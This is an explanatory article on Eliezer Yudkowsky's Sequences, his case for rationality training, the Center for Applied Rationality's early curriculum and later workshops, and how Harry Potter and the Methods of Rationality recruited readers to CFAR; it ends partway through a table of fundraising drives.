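# Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality" and the Center for Applied Rationality

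## Yudkowsky's case for rationality training, 2006–2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence theorist, known mainly for warning that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity. He never attended college, as John Horgan mentions in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

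Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog essays, known as the Sequences, on how people reason and how they go wrong. Most of them are now in an edited collection, *Rationality: A-Z*, whose book version is titled *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In March 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog on rationality, and moved his essays there as its first content. In this literature, "rationality" covers both forming accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality) and choosing actions that achieve one's goals (instrumental rationality).

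The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a Californian nonprofit that has taught thinking techniques at residential workshops since 2012. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. The essays came before both, and in them he argued that a school of reasoning should exist.

### Why an AI theorist wrote about human reasoning

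According to LessWrong's account of its own history, quoted in the LessWrong post *Book Review: How Minds Change* (2023), Yudkowsky tried and failed to teach people Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this account, he then withdrew to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills that such work requires, hoping for a culture that would supply researchers without him. Yudkowsky described the change more bluntly in his 2009 essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, writing that "after years of bogging down I threw up my hands" and took up the job of creating rationalists.

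Part of the trouble was persuading donors. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that AI research cannot compete for donations with a society for treating rare diseases in cute kittens unless donors know about scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a thousand victims as about a million. They also need to know that people judge by feeling and mistake the result for an estimate, and to consider how much good the next dollar will probably do. He reported that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining these ideas, but this is an insider's impression with nothing to compare it against.

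He made the same connection in a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. One of his examples was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable as it gains detail, although the probability that A and B are both true can never exceed the probability of A alone. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought this a ridiculous example, since "plausible" does not mean "probable". That distinction is fair, but when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the classic experiments, they asked which statement was more probable, and most people still chose the more detailed one. Anyone who forecasts a technology by telling a vivid story about it can make the same error.

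Yudkowsky also hoped that rationality training would help causes other than AI. In *Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote that plenty of causes, such as atheism and marijuana legalization, need supporters who reason a little better than usual. He said it was fine that many of the rationalists he created would take no interest in AI. He proposed that the various causes share the work of teaching, each accepting that some of its pupils would go elsewhere. Teachers would have to keep quiet about their own cause while teaching, "even though it is the best cause ever", which is a lot to ask of someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on one of the causes.

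### General skills before particular conclusions

In March and April 2009, Yudkowsky closed the Sequences with about thirty essays on how a community might develop and teach an art of reasoning. In his guide to this series, *The Craft and the Community*, he describes it as a list of action items and warnings for anyone who might try, and says it is not a complete recipe.

*Raising the Sanity Waterline*, his opening essay, starts with religion. Yudkowsky is an atheist, but he argued that winning the argument over religion would leave most of the problem unsolved. He compared religious belief to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the bird does nothing about the gas. He then asked what a teacher who could not mention religion in the classroom, or even hint at it, could teach that is true, useful in general, and would lead students to give up their religion anyway. Five years later,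 someone would survey the students and compare them with a control group. The ban matters because a teacher who could argue for atheism would produce students who had adopted a conclusion, and the survey could not distinguish them from students who had learned to think.

The syllabus Yudkowsky had in mind included what counts as evidence and why, Occam's razor, how to tell a real answer from one that merely ends curiosity, and how to let go of an old belief. He thought one undergraduate course with no prerequisites could briefly introduce nearly all of it. He complained that some Nobel laureates had evidently never taken such a course, and named the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann.

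Aumann is an observant Jew who is famous for a theorem about how ideally rational people must come to agree. Yudkowsky took his case to show that a person can master the theory of rationality and still not apply it outside work. A believer would take it to show that good reasoning does not lead to the loss of faith Yudkowsky expects. The proposed survey cannot settle that dispute because it counts loss of faith as a gain from the start. A tester could, however, keep the design and ask instead about any belief whose truth both sides already accept.

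### Reasoning as a martial art

Yudkowsky had compared rationality training to martial arts since his first blog post, in which he asked why there were no dojos for rationality. According to a later summary of *The Martial Art of Rationality*, everyone has the necessary machinery, just as everyone has muscles, and research on cognitive bias and probability has supplied a theory. People still needed to develop techniques for applying the theory to their own minds, and ways to teach those techniques. One reader replied that such dojos exist and are called universities. The answer in the comments was that a physics degree trains reasoning the way tennis trains muscles, incidentally and unsystematically.

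He returned to the question in March 2009 with *A Sense That More Is Possible*. People who call themselves rationalists, he wrote, mostly look like ordinary people with one more hobbyhorse. He doubted that even the best of them had mastered reasoning as well as the mathematician John Conway had mastered mathematics, or practised the way an Olympic runner does. In his view, they had received less systematic training than a first-dan black belt gets "in hitting people". He gave three reasons: few people see reasoning as something to systematize, train and test; success in training it is hard to verify; and rationalists work badly in groups. He included himself in the criticism, saying he was highly skilled at untangling confused questions but had only a street fighter's grasp of the rest.

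The people who later taught rationality remembered the essay for years. In *Creating a truly formidable Art*, a former member of CFAR looked back over a decade and recalled its sense of possibility, along with the Beisutsukai, the masters of reasoning in Yudkowsky's short stories.

Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that reasoning takes practice because, although the rules for an ideal reasoner are short, human errors are many and each needs its own repair. Bayes's theorem, for example, is one line: P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B), where P(A|B) is the probability of A once B is known. The error he thought most important was choosing a conclusion first and then finding arguments for it. He illustrated it with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. An honest inquirer lists the signs on each box, weighs them and writes the resulting probability at the bottom of the page. A salesman hired to sell box A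 writes "therefore box A contains the diamond" at the bottom and then fills the page above with arguments. His arguments can't change whether the bottom line is right. People often do this to themselves, and someone who knows Bayes's theorem by heart may still not notice when it happens.

One LessWrong contributor raised the serious objection that medicine already has a large literature on evidence and decisions, so a trained rationalist who became a doctor would probably be no better than other doctors. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this. He wrote in the series that no theorem guarantees that each partial step toward ideal reasoning brings an improvement, and that his limited experience suggested the large gains come only after a lot of progress. That may be true, but it also lets any school excuse a poor result by saying that its students had not yet gone far enough.

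Yudkowsky credits Daniel Burfoot, a LessWrong reader, with the remark that when everyone improvises and nobody trains, intelligence determines who reasons well. This raises another difficulty, because a school that admits clever applicants will have impressive graduates whatever it teaches, and an outsider can learn very little about its teaching by looking at them.

### Schools that multiply without evidence

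Yudkowsky took his warning about what happens to untested teaching from psychotherapy. He relied on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose book *House of Cards* drew on more than three hundred studies and research summaries. By Yudkowsky's account, patients in therapy recovered faster than people who did nothing, but no school of therapy did measurably better than another, therapists' years of experience made no visible difference, and patients did as well talking to a randomly chosen professor from another field.

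The schools multiplied anyway, and Yudkowsky thought the missing evidence was probably part of the reason. If nobody can show that one method works better than another, an ambitious therapist gains little by improving a method. He gains more by founding a new school, because charisma and good stories attract followers, who bring him prestige.

This picture of psychotherapy was already dated. Readers answered that cognitive behavioural therapy had beaten other approaches in randomized trials, and Yudkowsky added a note saying he remembered hearing of such evidence. The correction supports his larger point, because trials had separated one school from the rest.

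Yudkowsky drew a second warning from martial arts. In his guide to the series he recommends an essay by the philosopher Gillian Russell on bad habits of belief in the dojo. Students there can seldom test a technique in a real fight, which Yudkowsky calls "data poverty", but they go on trusting their teachers as if they could. Years of practice and reverence for past masters make the teaching hard to doubt. The wiki entry *Rationality Verification*, which Yudkowsky edited with Yoav Ravid and others, describes verification as possibly the largest problem for anyone who wants to train rationality.

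### Three levels of testing

In *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, dated 15 March 2009 in a later repost, Yudkowsky sorted possible tests of rationality by what each would allow a field to do.

A reputational test shows that a teacher or school has some real ability. Yudkowsky's example is a martial arts master who fights realistic duels against masters of other schools and does not lose too often. Running a hedge fund could serve the same purpose for reasoning. Such a test exposes frauds, but it cannot show what produced a win, because the master uses every technique at once, along with native talent.

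To find out which methods work, a field needs an experimental test, a standard measurement that researchers can apply to a hundred students of method A and a hundred of method B, assigned at random. Yudkowsky's model is the happiness-research question that asks people how good they feel on a scale from 1 to 10. One person's answer is unreliable, but averaging a hundred answers cuts the random error to a tenth, which makes even this crude question useful.

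The same question would be useless to an employer who wanted to hire only happy people, because every applicant would answer 10. Certifying individuals requires what Yudkowsky called an organizational test, which stays accurate for each person even when that person has strong reasons to cheat. He thought most existing tests were weak in this respect. Students cram for the SAT, the American college admission test, and colleges that both teach and grant degrees have a motive not to fail anyone. A hedge fund that sells what amounts to insurance against a market crash can report returns of 20 percent and look brilliant until the market crashes.

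Yudkowsky offered no test of rationality at any of these levels. He asked his readers to think of some, including stupid ones, and gave an email address for proposals that would work better if kept secret.

### What would count as success

His most concrete standard is in *A Sense That More Is Possible*. He complained that researchers who study how to correct a bias tend to have students practise for an hour and test them two weeks later. People who were serious, he wrote, would put half their applicants through version A of a three-month summer programme and half through version B, and survey them all five years later. This design would show which version was better, but not whether either worked, since two useless courses could also show no difference. Testing whether they worked would require the untrained control group from *Raising the Sanity Waterline*.

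Yudkowsky's other standard was that onlookers should be able to see the results. Graduates should have a "visible aura of formidability", and rationalists should be at the top of every elite whose selection has anything to do with thought. He set no figure for either standard, so a modest improvement in a five-year survey would meet the researcher's standard but fall far short of this one.

In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, the last essay of the series, Yudkowsky listed what his writing lacked: ways to overcome weakness of will, ways to coordinate groups, and the whole area of training, teaching and verification. He left these to his readers and told them not to take all their rationality from one author, a habit he associated with cults. He also suspected that people develop the art only while trying to accomplish something else, as he had while working on AI. Readers had disliked an earlier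 essay in which he urged teachers of rationality to keep a day job in another field, and he acknowledged that he might be wrong. In 2011 his own short-term goal was still a book, with the working title *The Art of Rationality* and 27 chapters planned.

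## Yudkowsky's part in CFAR's first curriculum, 2011–2013, and what remains of it

While Yudkowsky planned his book, his colleagues at MIRI started teaching. They held the first minicamp, a one-week trial course, in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011. Its announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, names three instructors, not including Yudkowsky: Luke Muehlhauser, Divia Melwani and Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008. MIRI paid for tuition, food and lodging because it wanted more capable people to research or fund ways of reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It received 112 applications for just over twenty places.

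The timetable had eight three-hour sessions on rationality, five on social skills such as body language and dress, and three on existential risk. The organizers advised newcomers to read at least twenty posts from the Sequences first, so Yudkowsky's essays were in effect the set text for a course that other people taught. A longer Rationality Boot Camp followed from mid-June to August.

### Founders and roles

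The EA Forum's reference entry *Center for Applied Rationality* says that Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012. Accounts of how Salamon came to the project differ slightly. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, written in late 2025, she says she worked on it "initially at Eliezer's suggestion". Jennifer Kahn's 2016 New York Times article, quoted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, says that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to find a way round the problem. Both can be true, since she could have volunteered for something Yudkowsky proposed. Salamon's own account is better evidence of whose idea it was, although she gave it fourteen years later.

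The founders planned from early on to make CFAR a separate organization. They drew up its legal papers in July 2011, under the name Feynman Foundation, while the boot camp was still running. Someone who joined in early 2012 recalled, in answer to the LessWrong question *Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization*, that the plan was to rely on MIRI for some months and then become independent. The staff had been calling the project "Rationality Org" when a reader remarked that this sounded like Scientology's Sea Org. MIRI announced the present name, Center for Applied Rationality, in May 2012.

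Yudkowsky's clearest teaching role came in 2012. Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) advertised two three-day camps at $650 and an eight-day camp at $1,500, and listed him as one of six instructors, with Salamon, Galef, Critch, Muehlhauser and Smith. The recommended reading had fallen to fifteen posts. He was also designing exercises with Salamon and several paid helpers. New staff would report to Salamon but might work directly with him to isolate a skill and invent exercises for it.

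To show that the camps were worth attending, Salamon published an anonymous exit survey from 2011. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated how glad they were to have come at 9.3 on average, and the improvement in their epistemic rationality at 6.9. One reader objected that people are very bad at judging how such an event has affected them, especially just afterward. Salamon thanked the reader, and told another that anyone who wanted proof of a changed life should wait for a later year, and that CFAR might never be able to provide it.

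### The five-second level

Yudkowsky's main contribution to the curriculum was a method for designing exercises. In *The 5-Second Level* (2011), he argued that anyone teaching a thinking skill must look at mental events that last five seconds or less. Most of what a teacher wants to convey happens at that scale, and the rest is chains of such events.

His post *Teachable Rationality Skills*, written in May 2011 after brainstorming sessions with Salamon, Critch and others at MIRI, turns this into a procedure. The designers list skills worth teaching, break each skill into five-second pieces, think of exercises that might train each piece, and then write the exercises in full. Yudkowsky described the last step, which the group had not yet begun, as the one "where the actual work takes place".

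The skill he used to explain the method was "be specific". He said that much of his help to other people consisted of asking them for an example. To break a skill down, he advised picturing one person who fails in a typical way and another who succeeds. For the failure he borrowed an illustration from the linguist S. I. Hayakawa, in which someone who is asked what "red" means replies that it is a colour, and then that a colour is a quality things have. The person who succeeds also begins to say that red is a colour, but stops and says that red is what a stop sign and a fire engine have in common. Yudkowsky divided that correction into four events:

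1. The speaker recognizes the statement as too abstract.
2. The speaker feels the need for a concrete example.
3. The lack of one is unpleasant enough to overcome laziness, since "red is a color" is the easier thing to say.
4. The speaker starts a practised procedure, such as searching memory for a case, inventing one, or asking what prompted the abstract remark in the first place.

Before the first event, the speaker must already be able to sense which of two statements is more abstract. "Come up with an example" is too coarse for the list because it names the result but not the mental steps that lead to it. Each event then needs its own exercise. For instance, one exercise might train people to spot an abstract statement, and another to run through invented examples until they find a good one.

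A reader thought Yudkowsky had misdiagnosed the conversation about red. In the reader's view, "It's a colour" is a useful first answer, and the trouble comes from following it with something even more abstract, so a good explanation goes one step up in abstraction and one step down. Yudkowsky agreed, and a few months later he said he was teaching colleagues to give a vivid example first and the general description after it.

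Salamon's "be specific" unit at the early camps did not seem to work. In *SotW: Be Specific* (April 2012), Yudkowsky recounts that her main exercise was to pick a category and ask people to name examples of it. Participants did learn the skill, but from instructors who kept asking them to be more specific and who spoke specifically themselves. Yudkowsky concluded that a master could pass the skill to an apprentice but that no exercise could yet teach it. This may be because someone who is asked for an example practises only the fourth event on his list, without having to notice for themselves that they are being vague. An instructor who interrupts a vague sentence shows the speaker when they should have noticed.

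The same post proposes that a statement is specific enough when the listener can use it to check the disputed point without taking the speaker's word for it. Yudkowsky had watched the investor Paul Graham question a founder who said his company could do things that a rival, MixPanel, could not. The founder offered his early revenue as support, but Graham could learn nothing about the product from that. Much later it emerged that customers could write their own measurements, such as the browsing behaviour of people who had spent more than $200, and Graham could then judge the difference for himself.

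In *The 5-Second Level* Yudkowsky also criticized his earlier writing. His second example was the moment when a person hears an offensive proposal and can either become indignant or ask about its consequences. He wrote that in the Sequences he would have explained the evolutionary psychology of politics or the game theory of punishment. He now thought a teacher should make students feel the temptation to be indignant and practise asking about consequences instead. He did not know which exercise would do this. He suggested confronting people with outrageous claims, but worried that nobody would become indignant in a classroom. People seemed to pick up the habit easily by watching others, as they had with "be specific".

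### Baseball, sunk costs and the demand for a test

In January 2012 the project advertised on LessWrong for people to help write the curriculum. It asked readers to imagine learning baseball from essays about technique, and said the new courses would have people throw, catch and hit. In a footnote, it compared reasoning to algebra, which students learn by drilling one rule at a time, and suggested that if the world knew algebra only from essays, an ordinary student with a book of exercises might outperform the best practitioners. The comparison also applies to the Sequences, which are essays. Salamon said that she used many basic habits, such as running low-effort tests, only about a tenth as often as would be useful.

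At that point the team had completed one session, on sunk costs, which are time or money already spent that no choice can recover. Letting such costs influence a decision is the sunk cost fallacy. The instructor alternated short explanations with three-minute bursts in which participants did as many written exercises as they could. Participants then paired up to look for examples in their own past and likely future. Some of the ideas came from the brainstorming of May 2011. In one exercise, a person who has paid $100 towards a $150 item rephrases the situation as an option to buy it for $50. In another, the person imagines having just been teleported into this life, with no past investment to defend. Participants were told to notice how the new description changed their thinking, whether or not it changed their decision.

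The team wanted each finished unit, which it called a kata after the set forms of martial arts, to last 90 minutes. The designers would test it on newcomers, make large changes and test it again. The advertisement called inventing examples a bottleneck. A unit on sunk costs might need twenty short stories, each showing that error and not a similar one.

A commenter then asked why the project was writing exercises, since Yudkowsky had earlier said, rightly in the commenter's view, that the field first needed a way to test rationality. One of the organizers replied that measures would be valuable and that work on them was progressing slowly, but that writing exercises did not make the lack of measures any worse. People who had tried the sunk cost unit seemed interested and began to notice examples in their own lives. The organizer added that dance classes had improved their dancing although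 nobody had measured it.

The commenter answered that psychotherapy gurus and martial arts masters could say the same, and that people trained to notice "post-colonial alienation" or signs of intelligent design would notice more of them too. Another reader took a middle position, arguing that sunk costs have a clear definition, so a teacher can at least check whether students identify them correctly, even if the benefit to their lives remains unknown.

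That is the most useful answer in the exchange, but even this modest test needed a reliable answer key, and readers found faults in the team's. In one item, Sandra has left her job and moved to New York for a boyfriend who now bores her, and she wonders whether to leave him. The key treated this as an example of the fallacy, but a reader pointed out that Sandra is never described as treating the move as a reason to stay. The first commenter advised that the first full-time employee should build a measure better than human intuition before anyone wrote more units. The project advertised for curriculum writers, illustrators and designers, and listed knowledge of research on teaching rationality only as a bonus.

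### The exercise prize

On 29 March 2012 the team asked on LessWrong for exercises, offering $50 for any suggestion it decided to test and $500 for any it adopted. Yudkowsky wrote the first request, *SotW: Check Consequentialism* ("SotW" stands for "skill of the week"). Consequentialism is the view that people should choose actions by their probable outcomes. The skill is to ask what good future events an action will cause.

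His example is a doctoral student who expects no better job or higher income from the degree, and continues only because stopping would waste the years already spent. Asking "What good comes of this?" does not help, because the student will answer that the work won't have been wasted. To help the student distinguish reasons that concern the future from those that don't, Yudkowsky suggested asking when the supposed benefit occurs and how long it lasts. The student could answer both questions about a higher salary, but not about "not having wasted three years".

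At the five-second level, a problem prompts the person to consider consequences. The person then either pictures future events directly or lists the reasons for acting and checks each one. If a reason fails the check, the person may be able to rescue it with a small effort by turning it into a real consequence. Finally, the person decides whether to change course and, if necessary, gives up the old plan. In a trial of the unit, some people used the rescue step to defend bad decisions by counting abandoning a sunk cost as a terrible consequence in itself. To use the step legitimately, they would estimate how bad the feeling would be, such as three days of feeling sick, and weigh that against two more years of work.

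Yudkowsky had already tried to teach this kind of skill with printed booklets. People worked alone, circling the bad reasons in short scenarios, and were unenthusiastic. He had also just taught an 80-minute unit on Bayes's rule to an audience of mostly programmers, and worried afterward that they could not apply it. His first thought was to hand out practice problems.

Four days later he watched Critch teach the same rule in Berkeley. Critch turned his back while a volunteer touched his neck with an object, and the volunteer told him it was either a phone or a pen. Critch put the odds at 60 to 40 in favour of a phone. The volunteer then asked how likely each object was to be red, green or blue, and Critch thought a phone the likelier. On learning that the object was one of those colours, he moved to 75 to 25 and turned round to look. It was a blue phone. He gave no exact figure for the evidence,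 but his answer implies that he thought a phone about twice as likely as a pen to have such a colour:

60/40 × 2 = 3/1 = 75/25

The students then played the game in pairs. Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor Salamon had thought of anything so physical and social, although it seemed embarrassingly obvious afterwards. CFAR adopted the game for its minicamp, and several participants said they finally understood the rule when they played it, according to LessWrong Wiki's *CFAR Exercise Prize*. The same page states that an exercise should train a skill by having people perform it, not merely illustrate an insight.

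One reader's entry for the consequentialism prize had a similar design. A group reads a dilemma, such as whether to stay in a disappointing restaurant after a 45-minute drive, and each member writes down a choice. A judge who has been out of the room hears only the possible outcomes, with no mention of the drive, and picks the best one. Members score a point if their choice matches the judge's. Other readers noticed that staying would also teach the diner something about the restaurant, which the judge's version left out.

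The prize rules did little to address the concern of the commenter who wanted a test first. The prize also covered unusually good ideas for verifying a skill, but the only stated criteria for an exercise were that it looked "good enough to try" and that the team decided to keep it. A team could apply those criteria quickly, and the criteria favoured exercises that participants enjoyed.

### What the classes took from the Sequences

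The earliest units closely followed Yudkowsky's essays. The session on Bayes's rule taught a subject he had written about at length, and the "be specific" unit trained people to avoid errors he had described in the part of the Sequences on mysterious answers. In early 2012 the team was also working on motivated cognition, which he had illustrated with a salesman who writes his conclusion first. Several techniques that CFAR later became known for came from elsewhere.

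| Class | What participants do | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | State odds, hear a new fact and revise the odds | Probability theory and Yudkowsky's essays; Critch devised the game |
| Being specific | Replace a general claim with a case the listener can check | Hayakawa and Yudkowsky's essays |
| Trigger-action plans (TAPs) | Choose a cue and a small action to perform whenever it occurs | Psychological research on "implementation intentions" |
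| Inner simulator | Imagine a plan in detail and notice whether its failure would be a surprise | Psychologists' work on intuitive judgement |
| Goal factoring | List the aims an activity serves and look for a better way to reach each | CFAR |
| Double crux | Two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds | CFAR |
| Focusing | Attend to a vague bodily feeling until some words fit it | The philosopher and psychologist Eugene Gendlin |

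By 2018 CFAR had its own canon, according to *Manage your personal autopilot* by Duncan Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, who called it a "large battery of techniques". Salamon still describes the classic material as descended from the Sequences, but the classes in the lower part of the table share the Sequences' general outlook more than their content. For example, an essay could persuade readers to care about changing their minds, but double crux gave two people a procedure to follow when they still disagreed.

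Some of the later classes resemble the early design work. In April 2012 Yudkowsky summarized "be specific" as a trigger (noticing that one's words are too abstract) and an action (moving to something more concrete), which is the form of a trigger-action plan. The brainstorming of May 2011 included an exercise for people who pursue two aims at once, such as good grades and learning, and would do better to pursue each separately. Goal factoring works in much the same way. These classes may also have had other sources, though, since psychologists were studying plans that tie an action to a cue long before 2011.

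### Participants who had not read the essays

In its fundraising post at the end of 2013, CFAR said that its initial workshops had worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. It said the workshops now also suited analytical people without that background, including a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher. Its evidence was that these participants were mostly happy with the workshop.

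Some LessWrong readers thought this was a loss. During a public question session in December 2019, one estimated that at least a quarter of the people at recent CFAR events had not read the Sequences, and was unsure whether all the staff had. The reader feared that such participants might gain insight into themselves without learning to express their reasoning in a form others could check and build on. Newer interests such as circling, a group exercise in describing what one feels and notices in the present moment, added to this worry.

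A CFAR staff member replied that many participants had lacked this background since the first paid workshops of 2013, and that CFAR had hoped to reach people for whom the essays did not "click". The workshops did not teach most of the skills in the Sequences, which would have taken more than four days. The essays had begun as preparation for the course, but instructors came to recommend them as further reading and gave participants at the main workshops a printed copy of one part, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. The staff member agreed that CFAR should make this style of thinking a more explicit part of its culture.

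CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2020. A pilot in June 2025, announced in *CFAR is running an experimental mini-workshop*, split its time about equally between traditional classes and new material. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, published that September, Salamon announced full workshops of four and a half days for about 25 people each, in California in November and near Austin in January 2026. Most participants would pay $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income.

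Salamon says roughly two-thirds of these workshops is classic material. According to *More details on CFAR's new workshops*, they keep almost all the notable parts of the old curriculum. The classic classes include trigger-action plans, inner simulator, goal factoring and Focusing. Participants also make a "bugs list" of things in their lives they would like to fix, and ask themselves "Hamming questions", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, about which of their problems matter most.

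The remaining third covers subjects that Salamon and some colleagues think the Sequences and the earlier workshops neglected. These include pride in craftsmanship, where people find the energy for difficult work, and the architect Christopher Alexander's ideas about beauty and structure. CFAR groups much of this under "honoring who-ness", its term for using techniques without overriding parts of oneself that one does not consciously understand. Salamon wants the workshops to resemble a convention with visitors from many schools of philosophy. In her view, it is a rationality convention because the people there care about forming true beliefs and making accurate predictions.

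All the instructors now work for CFAR very part-time. Salamon came to think that teaching and designing classes there can be healthy if people combine it with other work. She says that Yudkowsky said so first and that she did not believe him.

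## How the Harry Potter story sent readers to CFAR, from 2010 on

In 2011 Yudkowsky was planning a rationality book, but it stalled. He later explained that readers had found the drafts unexciting, and he suspected that his energy had gone into *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he was writing in his time off. He thought HPMOR and CFAR together had already done much of the good he expected from the book.

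### A serial written in spare time

Yudkowsky changed one fact in J. K. Rowling's novels, making Harry's aunt Petunia the wife of an Oxford professor. Harry has been homeschooled in science by the time he goes to Hogwarts, the school of magic, where he investigates how magic works. According to the encyclopedia article *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the serial ran on FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015 and had 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. Yudkowsky named several early chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* after findings in psychology, such as "The Planning Fallacy" (people underestimate how long a task will take) and "Positive Bias".

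Yudkowsky recalled in HPMOR's *Author's Note 119* (2015) that he wrote the first 365,000 words in nine months while working on other things. After Chapter 63 he slowed down badly, partly because he had begun to hold a "wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime" to higher standards. He also wrote in the note that a Harry Potter story was a good way to recruit contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad for research on aligning advanced AI with human values, which was MIRI's work, not CFAR's. He said this in the serial's last month, so recruitment may be a use he found for the story and not his reason for starting it.

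In April 2012, HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 85* reported 17,417 reviews and about 9.4 million page views on FanFiction.Net. Reading all 85 chapters took at least 85 page views, so there had been at most about 110,000 complete readings on that site. Many more people may have read a few chapters and stopped. The entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in an index of the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces a later statement that hundreds of thousands of people read the story.

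### Hermione and the 2-4-6 task

Yudkowsky taught through the story, as in chapter 8, where Harry has just met Hermione Granger and proposes a game. He writes down a rule about triplets of numbers, folds the paper, gives it to her, and tells her that 2-4-6 fits. She can propose as many triplets as she likes, and he will say whether each one fits. Once she feels sure, she states the rule and unfolds the paper. Harry tells her to think of him as Nature and the rule as one of his laws.

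Hermione tries 4-6-8 and 10-12-14, gets a yes each time, and already feels that she has tested enough. After a few more tries, she says that the numbers must go up by two. Harry hints that the game is harder than it looks, so she tries larger steps and decides that the numbers must go up by equal amounts. This is also wrong, because the rule Harry wrote down requires only that the numbers increase.

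Her mistake lies in which triplets she chose. Every triplet that goes up by two also increases, so any example that fits her first guess will get a yes, and a thousand of them could not show that the guess is wrong. She needs a triplet that her guess forbids and the real rule allows:

| Triplet | Answer if the rule is "up by two" | Harry's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4-6-8 | Yes | Yes |
| 10-12-14 | Yes | Yes |
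| 4-6-2 | No | No |
| 1-2-10 | No | Yes |

Only the last row separates the two rules.

Yudkowsky had already used the task in *Positive Bias*, an essay in the Sequences in which a teacher writes 2-4-6 on a blackboard and students submit triplets on index cards. One student tries 4-6-2, 4-6-8 and 10-12-14, then writes down a guess. Hermione tries two of the same triplets. The other, 4-6-2, gets a no, but it breaks both the student's guess and the real rule, so it can't show which is right. The essay presents the student's attempts as a finished record, while in the novel the reader follows Hermione one triplet at a time and may well share her growing confidence until she unfolds the paper. Yudkowsky later asked for something close to this in *The 5-Second Level*, where he wanted exercises to make students feel a temptation before learning to resist it.

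The psychology in the scene is sound. Peter Wason devised the task in 1960. *POC*, an Oxford University Press teaching page for psychology students, gives the same rule and explains that many people become convinced the rule is "even digits in ascending order" because they test nothing else. Typically only about 20 percent of people succeed, according to *Does Positivity Bias Explain Patterns of Performance on Wason's 2-4-6 Task?* (2002).

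A reader could still draw too broad a lesson from it. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" when the real rule is "consecutive even numbers", testing 1-2-3, which fits the guess, immediately shows that the guess is wrong. People get Wason's task wrong because the real rule is much wider than the guess that 2-4-6 suggests. The more general advice is to test cases where the guess and rival rules give different answers.

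One fan copied the start of the scene into a blog post, *Positive Bias* (2014), as a reminder to try the game on somebody. A reader who tried the game would have been doing something much like a CFAR exercise.

### What Yudkowsky asked of his readers

Yudkowsky posted author's notes on hpmor.com, where readers looked for news of the next chapter. Each note was mostly about fan art, writing advice and other people's stories. From early 2012 he also used the notes to find people for the new Center for Applied Rationality.

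On 10 February 2012, Yudkowsky explained that Chapter 83 was going slowly because he was helping to start a nonprofit that would invent and test exercises "for improving human sanity". HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 81* preserve this update and several that followed. He was looking for people to design the exercises, and for volunteers near San Francisco who could spend three hours on a Saturday afternoon trying them. He preferred volunteers who had not read the Sequences, who were easier to find among readers of a popular Harry Potter story than on LessWrong. In March he announced the project's provisional name, the Center for Modern Rationality, and asked for curriculum developers, teachers, assistants and a programmer.

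In early April Yudkowsky invited readers to apply for the three minicamps of 2012 and to enter the contest for new exercises. He joked that entrants would be inventing the bizarre drills, somehow never mentioned in the text, that Harry had been inflicting on his student army, the Chaos Legion. Later that month he told anyone interested in the June or July camp to "apply instantly", and announced a free week-long camp in August for 20 mathematically talented students aged 14 to 17. He ended by reminding readers that they could also read the Sequences.

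In *Progress Report*, Yudkowsky (2012) told readers in June that he had put almost everything else aside to finish his units for the May minicamp. He called the camp an overwhelming success by every measure the team had tried, but said long-term results would take a while. The team was running short of local test subjects. On 1 September he announced that he was going back to his main job at MIRI.

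In December 2012, Yudkowsky wrote in the note to Chapter 86 of HPMOR that he did not work for CFAR and that it did not pay him. He had told readers in earlier notes that he spent much of that spring and summer on its courses. He advertised four-day workshops in January and March 2013 for entrepreneurs, programmers and other ambitious people, and said they did not need to have read LessWrong.

The announcements continued until the story ended. In July 2013, HPMOR's *Author's Note Ch. 97* and the earlier notes on the same page listed workshops in California and New York, and Yudkowsky reported that the classes had improved since he last saw them. That autumn, in HPMOR's *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101*, he asked for test subjects who could take part online and then for applicants to run CFAR's operations. In *Progress Report, Jun 2014*, Yudkowsky (2014) gave four more workshop dates. In January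 2015, just before the final chapters, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for donations in *Author's Note, Ch. 103*, saying that nobody else was making an organized attempt to develop, test and teach the skills he sometimes gave his characters.

### Chapters in exchange for donations

Yudkowsky raised money for both MIRI and CFAR through the story. In March 2012 the two appeals were hard to separate, because MIRI still had to process donations for CFAR, then a new project. After that he kept the appeals separate, sometimes in different paragraphs of the same note. In most of these drives, other donors had promised to match readers' donations.

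| Date | For CFAR | For MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | – | Matching drive for $125,000, with faster chapters as the total rose |
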